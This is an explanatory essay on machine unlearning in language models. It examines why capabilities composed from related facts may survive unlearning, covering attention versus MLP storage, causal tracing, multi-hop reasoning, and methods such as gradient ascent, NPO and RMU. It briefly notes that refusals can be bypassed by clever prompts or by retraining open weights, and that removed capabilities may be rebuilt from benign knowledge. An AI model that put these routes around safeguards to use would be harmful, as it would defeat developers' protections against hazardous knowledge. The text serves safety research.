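# Why harmful capabilities built from related concepts are hard to unlearn

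## The question and the terms it needs

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or abilities and keeps the rest. In a large language model, an AI system that produces text by predicting one piece of a word at a time, the unwanted knowledge might be a private person's address, a copyrighted novel or the steps for making something dangerous. An address is a single fact, while a set of steps consists mostly of links between things that may be harmless on their own. Researchers don't yet know whether such links are harder to remove than single facts. One proposed explanation for why they might be is that the links may sit partly in the model's attention layers, while unlearning methods mainly disturb other parts.

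### What unlearning is for

Privacy was the first reason developers needed to remove data from trained models. Laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation let people demand the deletion of their data, but deleting a database entry doesn't change a model that has already trained on it. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, describes an early remedy that split the training data into shards, so that honouring a request meant retraining only the part of the system that depended on one shard. This works only if the developer planned for it before training. Copyright disputes later gave developers another reason to remove data.

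The safety motive is different. Developers commonly train models to refuse dangerous requests, but refusal leaves the knowledge in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A clever prompt can sometimes get past the refusal, and anyone who has downloaded the weights can try to train it away. Neither method could recover knowledge that the model lacked. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) describes the promise of unlearning in roughly these terms, but only to dispute it. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) names biology, chemistry and cybersecurity among the sensitive domains. Much of the knowledge in these domains is dual-use, meaning that it serves both harmful and legitimate purposes, so a developer cannot simply delete the subject.

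### Retraining as the standard

The cleanest way to make a model lose something is to take the relevant data out of the training set and train again from nothing. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, build their definition of unlearning on this. Call the full training data D. The forget set F is the part whose influence has to go, and the retain set R is everything else, D without F. An unlearning procedure takes the model trained on D and turns it into a new model, Θ′. Unlearning is exact if

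L(Θ′) = L(Θ_R),

where Θ_R is a model trained on R alone and L stands for the probability distribution over the models that a procedure can produce. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, and two runs on identical data end with different weights. Approximate unlearning relaxes the equality: the distance between the two distributions has to stay below some tolerance, and the researcher may measure that distance in the weights or in the model's behaviour.

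Almost nobody retrains a large model for this purpose. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that retraining a frontier model is often prohibitively expensive, and a developer may lack the original training pipeline or a record of what each document contained. Practical methods therefore adjust the finished model, using a forget set of examples of what it should lose and a retain set of examples of what it should keep.

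Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for the deletion of a precisely specified dataset, which excludes most of this work. Nobody can list the documents from which a model acquired a hazardous skill. A developer instead has a policy about what the model should not do, and must decide whether it covers only step-by-step instructions or the surrounding chemistry too. Safety researchers generally use the word in a wider sense, which is the relevant one for hazardous knowledge, but the objection matters in practice. Without a model retrained on only the remaining data for comparison, it is hard to tell whether a surviving answer is a failure of the method or something that any model trained on that data could have produced.

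### A fact, a chain and a capability

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, work through a harmless pair:

(Louis Joseph, country of citizenship, France)
(France, continent, Europe)

A single-hop question, such as "Of which country was Louis Joseph a citizen?", needs one triple. A multi-hop question needs several. "On which continent did Louis Joseph hold citizenship?" needs one triple linking him to France and another linking France to Europe, though the question never mentions France. In *Breaking Chains*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) define a chain as a sequence of triples (s₁, r₁, o₁), …, (sₙ, rₙ, oₙ) in which the object of each is the subject of the next, oᵢ = sᵢ₊₁. The question supplies s₁ and the relations, and the answer is oₙ. Other questions combine triples differently.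 Qian and colleagues also write questions that require ruling out candidates or finding something that satisfies two conditions.

A capability is broader than a chain. Suppose someone gives the model a list of two hundred wedding guests and asks it to sort them by continent of citizenship. The model needs many facts about people's citizenship, many facts about countries, and the skill of joining the two. It can also sort people absent from its training data. If the list says that a guest is a Chilean baker, the model can place the baker under South America. This is a composed capability, one that rests on several pieces of knowledge, none of which is enough alone. Deleting Louis Joseph's citizenship would misplace at most one guest. In hazardous domains, developers usually worry more about the capability than about any one fact.

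Even in the two-triple case, a developer has to choose what to remove, and every choice has a catch.

| What goes | What should still work | The catch |
|---|---|---|
| Louis Joseph's French citizenship | Placing France in Europe | Other facts about him, or just the sound of his name, may still point to France |
| France's place in Europe | Naming Louis Joseph's country | The same question fails for every other French citizen |
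| Only the joined answer, that Louis Joseph was a citizen in Europe | Both single-hop questions | Anyone can ask the two questions in turn and join the answers |
| The skill of joining citizenship to continent | All single-hop questions | The guest list comes out unsorted |

There is no agreed rule for how far a deletion should spread. Choi and colleagues expect a model that has unlearned one fact in a chain to lose the multi-hop answers that depend on it too. But they concede that people may dispute how many hops a deletion should reach, since facts connect to other facts almost endlessly. Dual-use knowledge often resembles the third row of the table, because a developer wants to keep the separate pieces and the harm comes from combining them.

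### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, and the argument about attention depends on how a transformer divides its work. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token's position, the model holds a long list of numbers, and each layer adds something to that list. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, but the other components read from it and add their results back.

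A layer has two such components, attention and an MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron). If h is the stream as it enters the layer, then, with some rescaling left out,

h′ = h + Attention(h)
h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer. Attention moves information from one position in the text to another. Each attention layer contains several heads working in parallel. For a given position, a head computes how much weight to put on that position and on each earlier one, and adds a correspondingly weighted mixture of what it reads there. The MLP works on one position at a time. It applies the same transformation everywhere and has no access to the other positions except through what attention has already brought in.

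To complete the prompt "Louis Joseph was a citizen of a country on the continent of", a model has to predict the next word from the position of the final "of". Without attention, it could use only that word. In the textbook account, MLP layers at the position of "Joseph" add information about him, an attention head carries some of it, including his country, France, to the last position, and MLP layers there map France to Europe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the usual view that attention mainly routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform it and retrieve facts. On that account, someone who wants to delete a fact should look in the MLPs.

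But a head can do more than move information unchanged. Elhage and colleagues distinguish where a head reads from and what it reads and writes, and training sets the weights for both. A head could therefore pick out citizenship and ignore date of birth, or write something at the destination that differs from what it read at the source. The design therefore allows heads to hold some knowledge of relations.

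A circuit is the set of components and connections that together produce a given behaviour, such as answering the continent question. Localization is the search for the components that matter for a piece of knowledge, often to change only those.

### The hypothesis in four claims

The idea that links are harder to unlearn because attention carries them is really four claims, and they can fail separately.

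1. Attention layers carry part of a model's knowledge of relations.
2. Unlearning methods leave that part largely intact.
3. Composed knowledge therefore survives unlearning more often than single facts do.
4. The same holds for hazardous capabilities.

The claim about attention takes its form from *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?* (2024), which approaches localization from the relation in a triple as well as from the entity. The claim requires only that attention hold enough relations to matter after the MLPs have changed, and the MLPs may hold relations too.

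The conjecture that unlearning spares this share is closer to one by Qian and colleagues, who propose that current methods suppress the surface routes to a fact but barely change the relational structure beneath. This is their interpretation of how unlearned models behave, and they did not test it inside the attention layers. Many methods can adjust every weight in the model, including those in attention, so "intact" has to mean that the attention layers still do the same job, not that their weights stay the same.

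Choi and colleagues put the survival of chains to the test directly, by asking whether the removal of one hop also removes the multi-hop answer. A fair comparison is harder than it looks, because models often do worse on chains to begin with. Qian and colleagues therefore score forgetting as

1 − (accuracy after unlearning ÷ accuracy before).

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 single-hop questions correctly before unlearning and 45 after, and 60 of 100 multi-hop questions before and 45 after. The final accuracy is the same, but the forgetting scores are 0.5 and 0.25, so multi-hop knowledge has survived better. Guessing also complicates the comparison. There are about two hundred countries but only seven continents, so a model that has truly lost Louis Joseph's citizenship will still guess the right continent fairly often.

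The step to hazardous capabilities is the longest. Barez and colleagues warn in their 2025 review that models may rebuild a removed capability from benign knowledge, which makes the step plausible. But a two-link question about citizenship is much simpler than a long practical procedure, so evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

### Three rival explanations

Chains could outlast single facts for reasons that have nothing to do with attention in particular.

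- Redundancy: the model has several stored routes to the same answer, and unlearning closed only some of them.
- Shared parts: the unwanted knowledge depends on facts or components that permitted abilities also need, so a method that protects those abilities protects it too.
- Fresh inference: the answer is not stored anywhere, and the model works it out at the time of the question from facts that nobody removed.

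Shumailov and colleagues give a toy example that covers the last two. They define a cat as something with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger as a cat that is big and striped, and a zebra as something big and striped that gallops. Exact unlearning can remove "tiger", but "big" and "striped" have to stay because "zebra" is defined with them. Anyone can then reintroduce the concept by describing a big striped cat in the prompt, and the model can reason about it from there.

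Any of these could produce surviving chains even if the model's attention layers stored no relations. A test that only counts correct answers can therefore support the claim that chains survive, but it cannot show that attention is the reason.

Fresh inference is the easiest to check, at least in principle, because it should also occur in a model trained without the forget set. If such a model answers the continent question as often as the unlearned one, there is no failure of unlearning to explain. This comparison is practical with small models, or with invented facts that researchers add to an existing model in a short extra round of training. Researchers can also remove the supporting facts, which should eliminate any answer the model was deriving from them.

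To tell whether attention stores relational knowledge or only transports it, a researcher has to intervene on the weights. The common technique, activation patching, replaces the numbers flowing through the model at one point with numbers from another run. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) explains that this also overwrites everything earlier layers had contributed, so a component that extracts a fact looks the same as one that passes it along. The paper instead takes two versions of a model, one of which has learned some new facts, and swaps chosen weights from that version into the other. Swapping in only the attention weights should transfer a good part of the relational knowledge if attention stores it, and little if attention only transports it.

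With redundancy, by contrast, disabling either of two routes would change little, but disabling both would remove the answer. Redundancy is also the easiest rival explanation to miss, because researchers can find one real pathway, confirm that it matters, and overlook another that produces the same answer.

Collateral damage would be strong evidence for the shared-parts explanation. If the surviving knowledge runs through components that benign abilities also use, removing it should harm those abilities, and chains built from widely used links should survive more often than chains built from obscure ones. Choi and colleagues place any triple that appears in more than two multi-hop questions in the retain set. This is sensible if the aim is to avoid breaking the model, but it leaves the most heavily shared links out of the forget set, and the effect of shared parts would be most likely to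 show in those links.

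## Where a transformer keeps entities and relations

Unlearning can miss relations in a model's attention layers only if those layers store relations. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers interfere with one part of a model while it completes a sentence such as "Louis Joseph was a citizen of", then measure how the answer changes. The results are fairly consistent on how models recall a single fact. They are less clear on relations, partly because attention would look important in many of these experiments even if it stored nothing.

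### How a model recalls a single fact

The standard account comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023). They studied two older open models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (answer "Apple").

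Early MLP layers first build a description of the subject at its last word, here "Music". To inspect it, the researchers converted the activations (the numbers computed inside the model) into a ranking of the whole vocabulary, using the same operation that turns the final layer into a prediction. For Iron Man, the top words included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off ten early MLP layers in a row at that position cut this share by about 88%, while switching off attention there cut it by less than 30%.

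Meanwhile, the relation moves to the last position in the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. The evidence comes from attention knockout, a technique that blocks one position from attending to another over a window of layers. Blocking the last position from attending to the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by 35–45%. Blocking it from attending to the subject lowered the probability by up to 60%, with the largest drop in later layers. So the last position already holds the relation by the time it attends to the subject.

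In the last step, attention heads in the upper layers pick out the attribute that the relation specifies. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the eventual answer was the top word in at least one attention layer's output, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. The heads were selecting the answer rather than passing on a finished one, because the right word ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's representation before a head moved it to the top.

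Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact Finding*, looked more closely at the early layers. They gave Pythia 2.8B, another open model, the names of 1,500 athletes and had it supply each one's sport. The first two attention layers combine "Michael" and "Jordan" at one position, and MLP layers 2 to 6 then turn the pair into a representation from which a linear formula can extract "basketball". No single layer or small group of neurons performed this lookup, and after six or seven person-months the researchers recommended treating those MLP layers as a black box.

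According to work that Nanda and colleagues cite, some of the heads that extract an athlete's sport do so even when the prompt calls for something else. This fits *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), which describes recall as several mechanisms whose contributions add up. A head that always promotes sports and another component that responds to the question's wording can together make "basketball" the top prediction, though neither would do so alone.

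Even the standard account therefore gives attention some role in handling relations. An attention head can select a subject's owner rather than its founding date only if something makes it sensitive to ownership. That sensitivity could come from the head's own weights, or from a signal that MLP layers produce and the head only uses.

### Causal tracing

The idea that MLP layers hold facts owes much to causal tracing. Meng's *Interpreting and Editing Memory in Large Transformer Language Models* used interventions of this kind and concluded that factual recall corresponds to a "sparse, localizable computation" in the MLP weights. Causal tracing runs the same prompt three times. One example is "The Space Needle is in the city of", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

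1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researcher records all its activations. The probability of "Seattle" is 0.923.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the numbers that represent the words "The Space Needle" as they enter the model. The probability of "Seattle" drops to 0.001.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher puts back one activation from the clean run, at a chosen word and layer. Everything after that point proceeds as usual.

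If restoring a single activation brings "Seattle" back, that activation must have carried information that the noise destroyed. The indirect effect of the activation h at word i and layer l measures how much:

IE = P(y | corrupted, with clean hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾) − P(y | corrupted)

Here y is the correct answer. If restoration raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.401, the indirect effect would be 0.400. Averaging the effect over many prompts gives a map of the words and layers that matter. Researchers often restore several neighbouring layers together, so the map is somewhat blurred.

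When noise is added to the subject, the map highlights early and middle MLP layers at the subject's last word, where Geva and colleagues found that the description of the subject forms.

### Moving the noise to the relation

*Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?* changed which words received the noise. In the Louis Joseph prompt, this would mean leaving his name alone and corrupting "was a citizen of". It applied the three-step procedure to GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J, using 1,207 factual statements. It also repeated the restored run while holding either the attention outputs or the MLP outputs at their corrupted values, to test which route the recovered information took.

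The results were different for relations. Restoring early layers at the relation words helped, as did restoring the last layers at the final word, where the effect came through the MLPs. Restoring the middle attention layers at the last corrupted word also had a pronounced effect. The researchers associated relations with upper MLP layers and middle-to-upper attention layers, and concluded that attention encodes a significant part of a model's relational knowledge.

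They supported this with an editing experiment. A fact links an entity and a relation, so changing it from either side should have the same result. They used several editing methods, including ROME, which in its standard form rewrites one matrix in one MLP layer so that a given input pattern leads to a new answer. The scores below measure reliability, the percentage of tests on which the edited model gave the intended answer.

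| Model | What ROME edited | Score on entity tests | Score on relation tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Relation | 27.92 | 99.99 |
| GPT-2 XL | Entity | 99.93 | 96.12 |
| GPT-J | Relation | 30.95 | 100.0 |
| GPT-J | Entity | 99.99 | 91.37 |

Editing the relation worked almost perfectly on relation tests but mostly failed on entity tests. Editing the entity carried over to relation tests quite well, although less so when the researchers rephrased the prompts. On GPT-2 XL, entity edits scored 96.6 on rephrased entity prompts and 74.46 on rephrased relation prompts. The researchers took the failure of relation edits on entity tests as a sign that models represent entities and relations separately, but separate stores would more naturally produce failures in both directions.

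There are other reasons to be careful with these numbers. The paper gives little detail about how the entity tests differed from the relation tests, so some of the gap could come from the prompts. ROME works by attaching a new answer to a particular input pattern, so an edit attached to the words for a relation may not trigger when a test leads with the entity, wherever the original fact was stored. If the researchers used ROME in its standard form, they reached 99.99 on relation tests by changing an MLP matrix, which weakens the case that relations are stored in attention.

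### Storage and transport

A more basic problem with the tracing result is that causal tracing, like other forms of activation patching, has trouble distinguishing components that store information from components that transport it. If noise has corrupted the words "was a citizen of", then restoring any component that carries clean information about those words to where the model uses it will recover some of the answer.

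Causal tracing can show a strong effect in attention even when the attention weights contain nothing about the relation being tested. This would happen in a model whose attention heads only copy and whose MLP layers hold everything it has learned about citizenship. At the relation words, the MLPs would detect that the prompt concerns citizenship. A head would copy that signal forward, and other MLPs would use it to produce "France". Adding noise to the relation words would break this process, and restoring the copying head's output would repair it. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values wouldn't locate the knowledge either, because it shows that the signal passed through attention but not where it came from.

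Experiments on real models support the same point, using relations that first appear in the prompt. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) gave models prompts that placed coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, and asked what one of the boxes contained. They found a direction in the activations of middle layers that tracks the order in which items appear. When they shifted the activation for Box Z one step along that direction in Llama 2 7B, the model answered that the box contained the stone, and when they shifted it two steps, the model answered that it contained the map. The link between coffee and Box Z existed only in the prompt, so the weights could not have stored it beforehand. Evidently, a middle layer can have a large causal effect on which things a model connects without storing the connection.

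Better evidence for storage comes from the weights themselves. Geva and colleagues examined what each attention head would do to any word it read, by computing

G = Eᵀ W_VO E

where E contains the model's numerical representations of all the words in its vocabulary and W_VO is the transformation that the head applies to what it reads. Each row of G then gives the words that the head promotes when it reads a given word. For 30.2% of the cases in GPT-2 where attention extracted the answer, and 39.3% in GPT-J, some head had the right answer among its top ten outputs for one of the subject's words. In GPT-2 these links were spread over 150 heads, mostly in the upper layers, and the busiest heads contained hundreds of them.

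This supports the claim that attention weights store facts, at least in part. It is an approximation, since a working head takes as input the enriched description of a subject, not the bare word. It also shows storage of individual facts rather than knowledge of relations. A head that links "Beats" to "Apple" stores a fact about one company and may not help identify the owner of any other.

The balance between attention and MLPs may also depend on the model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) compares several model families and reports that early MLP layers matter most in GPT-type models, which agrees with the older work. In Qwen-based models, factual associations were more concentrated in attention than in the MLPs. The method again involves corrupting the input and measuring how much each component matters, so it has the same difficulty with transport.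 But both types of model have to move information between positions, so transport alone does not obviously explain the difference. If the difference is real, conclusions from GPT-2 XL and GPT-J about which layers an unlearning method should target may not apply to newer models.

### Neurons that respond to a relation

There is also good evidence that MLP layers help store relations. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for MLP neurons in Llama 2 that respond to a relation regardless of the entity. They used 12 relations, such as a company's chief executive or the continent of a landmark. For each relation, they scored every MLP neuron on how well its activity distinguished prompts about that relation from prompts about the others. They then zeroed the outputs of the 3,000 highest-scoring neurons, which make up under 0.4% of the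 MLP neurons in the 7-billion-parameter model.

For each relation, the test used 50 facts about subjects that had not appeared in the search. Switching off the neurons found in the search noticeably lowered accuracy for most relations, while switching off 3,000 random neurons made little difference. The search facts and test facts had only the relation in common, so the damage must have affected something about the relation itself. Most of the neurons found in the search were in the middle layers.

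The effect varied widely between relations. Switching off 50 neurons reduced accuracy on the constellations of stars from 80% to 50%, but the model still got about 20% of people's occupations right after losing 50,000 neurons. Facts that appeared more often in a large public text collection also tended to survive better, although the difference was statistically significant only in the 13-billion-parameter model.

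A follow-up test is relevant to redundancy, one of the rival explanations for why knowledge survives unlearning. Liu and colleagues selected prompts that the model answered correctly with 1,000 neurons off but got wrong with 3,000 off. If the additional 2,000 neurons had held those facts, switching off only those should have produced the same errors, but it did so for just 25 of 103 prompts across the 12 relations. The model got the rest wrong only when all 3,000 were off, so it seems able to answer them using either the first 1,000 neurons or the other 2,000. An unlearning method that disabled only one of these sets would appear to have little effect.

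Neurons for different relations also overlap, which matters when a model chains relations together. Switching off the neurons for a person's father made answers about mothers worse. Switching off those for a landmark's country improved answers about its continent in the smaller model but worsened them in the larger one. Liu and colleagues suggest that the larger model uses the country to help identify the continent, much as a model might use France to place Louis Joseph in Europe.

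These findings do not rule out that attention layers also hold some of this knowledge. The main experiments searched only the MLP layers, because earlier studies had found most knowledge there, so they could not have found relation-specific parts anywhere else. A version of the transport problem applies here too, since a neuron that recognises a question about citizenship may be essential for answering it without storing anyone's citizenship.

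### Finding a fact and changing it

Even if tracing correctly identifies where a model keeps a fact, that is not necessarily the place to edit it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) directly tested the assumption that the two locations match and found that it failed.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" (Hase et al., 2023) traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly through the model's MLP layers, then used ROME to insert a false answer for each fact at different layers. The strength of the tracing effect at a layer barely predicted how well an edit there worked. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result for each fact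 raised this to 94.8%.

Hase and colleagues then tried other versions of the task, including one close to unlearning, in which the edit lowers the probability of the true answer without substituting a false one. The location found by tracing barely helped predict edit success there either. It explained at most another 3.2% of the variation across all the tasks and editing methods they tried.

Their suggested explanation is that an edit in one layer can override information that builds up in others. ROME achieved an average success score above 96% at every layer they tested except the last, which would be odd if ROME had to find and replace a single stored copy of the fact. The explanation also implies that a successful edit is weak evidence that the old fact is gone, because the model may still contain it and the edit may be overriding it with a stronger signal.

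This weakens both parts of the case that transformers keep relations in attention. The editing scores in *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?* can't show where relations are, because edits can succeed far from where tracing finds a fact. The tracing results alone can't justify aiming an unlearning method at attention. Hase and colleagues add that tracing may still be right about where activations carry information, which is a different question from where to intervene. Their experiments covered only MLP layers, short factual prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters. They leave open whether edits would do better if aimed at the fact-lookup layers identified by a closer study of the circuit.

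### Joining two facts without writing out the steps

A model can answer the question about Louis Joseph's continent in two ways. It can write out "Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, and France is in Europe", which puts France in the text and makes the second step an ordinary single-hop question. Or it can answer "Europe" immediately, so that any combining of the two facts happens inside its layers. Researchers call the second way latent reasoning, and they call France, which connects the two facts, the bridge entity.

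A model that works out "Europe" from two facts should lose the answer if unlearning removes either fact, but a model that has memorised that Louis Joseph was a citizen of a European country can keep the answer even after losing both. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) argue that if models recall complex facts whole, editing the basic facts will never be enough to change the complex ones.

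Yang and colleagues looked for signs of latent reasoning in three sizes of Llama 2, using 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They first checked whether mentioning "Superstition" rather than another song strengthened the model's internal signal for Stevie Wonder. It did in about 70% of cases for the smallest model, compared with 50% by chance. They then strengthened that signal artificially and checked whether the answer moved closer to the one the model gave when asked directly about Stevie Wonder's mother. It did in about 60% of cases. Both steps succeeded in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. Larger models were better at the first step but not the second. Results also varied widely by question type. For up to 23% of the types, both steps succeeded in more than 80% of prompts.

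Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, traced the order of processing steps in six Llama and Pythia models. They inserted activations from one prompt into a second prompt that led the model to describe what the activations represented. This revealed the bridge entity in 41–78% of cases, depending on the model and whether its answer was right. On prompts that the 40-layer Llama 2 13B answered correctly, the bridge entity first appeared around layer 8 on average, and the final answer around layer 17. Between those layers, information passed to the last token position.

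On correctly answered prompts, MLP layers promoted the final answer more often than attention did in all six models, by 68.5% to 28.8% in Llama 2 13B. Geva and colleagues had found roughly the reverse for single facts, though in different models and with different prompts. The MLP result counts somewhat against the idea that attention makes chains special. However, Biran and colleagues did not trace how the relations themselves, such as "mother" and "singer", enter the computation, which the idea depends on most.

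They also suggested that models often fail on a chain despite recalling both links because the bridge entity may emerge so late that the remaining layers no longer contain the second fact. To test this, they copied activations from later layers back into earlier ones, which gave the model another chance to use them. This produced the right answer for 32–66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position they patched. These are best-case figures because they tried many combinations of layers for each failure and counted any that worked. If this explanation is right, a model needs the fact that France is in Europe in its early layers when a question begins with France, and in its later layers when France is the bridge. Removing the fact at only one depth could leave the other copy usable.

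When a question uses real-world facts, it is hard to tell whether a model joined two facts or remembered the answer. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) points out that a model can answer correctly just because the subject and the answer often appear together in its training data. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by inventing the facts. They put statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing" in separate documents and trained models, including Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o, on them. The models learned the individual facts and could generally join them when they wrote out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to name the birthplace of Russ's spouse immediately.

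Balesni and colleagues tried to fix this in Llama 3 8B by training the first facts into lower layers and the second facts into higher ones, so that the lookups would happen in order. It didn't help, which suggests that layer order is not the whole problem. Models could combine two invented facts when both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, and they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. After learning that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, Llama 3 8B could sometimes answer questions about the creator of that person's favourite language. Average accuracy on such questions was about 20%, far higher than when both facts were invented, and no shortcut could explain it.

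The researchers suspect a mismatch in how models represent the bridge entity. Learning that Russ is married to Hay teaches a model to produce "Hay" as an output, but to work out where Russ's spouse was born, the model needs Hay in a form that works as an input. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found direct support for such a mismatch in an eight-layer model that they trained from scratch on invented symbols. The training data included every individual fact but only some of the combinations. The model could later combine new pairs of facts if the second fact had been the second step of a combination in training. If that fact had appeared only on its own, the model kept failing however long it was trained.

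By layer 5, the small model had formed the bridge entity correctly in both situations. The failure came from the layers above, which had not learned to look anything up because, for single facts, they had only needed to turn a finished answer into a word. When Zhang and colleagues trained those layers on the same single facts, presented as internal representations instead of words, performance on the failing combinations improved substantially. In that model, the upper layers had to learn the ability to join facts in addition to the facts, so a developer could in principle have one without the other.

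It is less clear whether large models learn it well. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes models trained from scratch with up to 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of text. The test gave three people's birth years, stated that three other people were born in the same years as them, and asked for the birth year of one of the others. Guessing among the three years would give 33.3% accuracy. Only the largest transformers reached about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of background text to the prompt removed most of that advantage. All the models scored above 99% on the single-hop version. Llama 3 8B, which is the same size as the largest of these models, could combine some facts from a prompt in tests by Balesni and colleagues, so size is not the only factor. Their comparison of larger commercial models on real-world questions suggests that the gap between immediate and step-by-step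 answers may be narrowing with scale.

Larger models may not follow the order that Biran and colleagues describe, either. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether latent reasoning proceeds hop by hop through the layers. Balesni and colleagues also cite circuit research that found two-hop circuits operating alongside shortcuts in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In such a model, deleting the fact that Louis Joseph was French would break the circuit that passes through France, but a shortcut from his name to Europe could still supply the answer.

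## What unlearning methods change in a model

Most unlearning methods fine-tune a model to reduce a loss, a number measuring how far the model is from the desired behaviour, without first locating where the model stores a fact. Training changes whichever weights lower the loss most easily, unless the researcher has frozen some of them, so these methods neither target attention nor avoid it. Several newer methods change only one kind of component, but the kind differs between methods.

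### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training raises the probability of each next token in a text. Gradient ascent lowers it for the texts in the forget set F. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KUDA*, write the loss, which training minimises, as

L_forget = E_F [ Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x_<t) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, xₜ is the token at position t, x_<t is everything before it, and p_θ is the probability that the model gives to xₜ after reading x_<t. E_F means the average over the texts in F. This loss alone quickly ruins a model, so researchers usually add a retain term, computed on the retain set R:

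L = L_forget + α L_retain
L_retain = −E_R [ Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x_<t) ]

The retain term is ordinary training on text that the model should still handle well, and α sets how much this term counts. A common alternative keeps the model's predictions on R close to those of the original model. In the standard version, training can change every weight, including those in attention.

The forget term in the loss has no lower bound. Cutting a token's probability to a tenth lowers the loss by 2.3, whether the probability goes from 50% to 5% or from 0.005% to 0.0005%. Suppressing words that the model no longer produces therefore lowers the loss as much as removing knowledge that it still has, and the damage spreads beyond the targeted knowledge.

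*Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say* (Tan, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors. When asked where the author Evelyn Desmet was born, the model answered Brussels before unlearning. After gradient ascent with a retain term, it produced a fragment about "a lonely survivor on a post-apocalyptic earth".

TOFU has 200 such authors with 20 questions each. Researchers train a model on all of them, then try to remove a few. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning* (Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested gradient ascent with a retain term. Trying to remove two authors lowered a combined score for the remaining knowledge from 75.8 to 66.6, while trying to remove ten lowered it from 75.8 to 29.3.

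### Negative preference optimization

Negative preference optimization (NPO) supplies the missing floor. It needs a frozen copy of the original model for reference, and its loss is

L_NPO = −(2/β) E_F [ log σ( −β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ) ]

where x is a prompt, y is the unwanted answer, and π_θ and π_ref are the probabilities that the current and original models give to y. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a positive constant.

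Write r for the ratio of the two probabilities. The expression inside the average then simplifies, and the loss for one answer is (2/β) log(1 + r^β). Its slope with respect to log r, which measures how hard training pushes the answer down, is

2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start, r is 1 and the slope is 1, the same as for gradient ascent. With β = 1, the slope falls to 0.18 once the answer is a tenth as likely as before, and to 0.02 once it is a hundredth as likely. The slope for gradient ascent would still be 1. As β approaches zero, the slope stays near 1 for longer and NPO approaches gradient ascent.

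NPO also changes every weight by default and usually needs a retain term. It collapses less often, but on TOFU, models still lost much of the knowledge they were meant to keep, with scores of about 57 after NPO removed either ten or twenty authors. NPO can also stop before it removes enough of the unwanted knowledge. On MUSE, a benchmark that uses news articles and the Harry Potter books, Zare Zade and colleagues found that NPO lowered a model's score on questions about the unwanted news articles from 64.4 to about 55. A model that had never trained on those articles scored 32.8.

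Some methods give the model a replacement answer instead, typically a refusal such as "I don't know". This keeps the output readable, but the model also refuses questions about people who resemble the target. In a test with real people whom the model already knew well, one version reduced the score for comparable people from 61.4 to zero, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, fell only from 63.8 to 62.5. The zero may exaggerate the damage, because the score is a harmonic mean of several measures and is zero if any one of them is. Still, a model that keeps its general knowledge but fails on similar people has probably learned to refuse a type of question rather than lost the facts.

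### Representation misdirection

Gradient ascent and NPO both act on the words that a model produces. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*, acts on the activations inside it. It takes two collections of text, one about the hazardous subject and one of ordinary material, and has a separate loss for each:

L_forget = E_F [ (1/L_f) Σₜ ‖M_new(t) − c·u‖² ]
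L_retain = E_R [ (1/L_r) Σₜ ‖M_new(t) − M_old(t)‖² ]
L = L_forget + α L_retain

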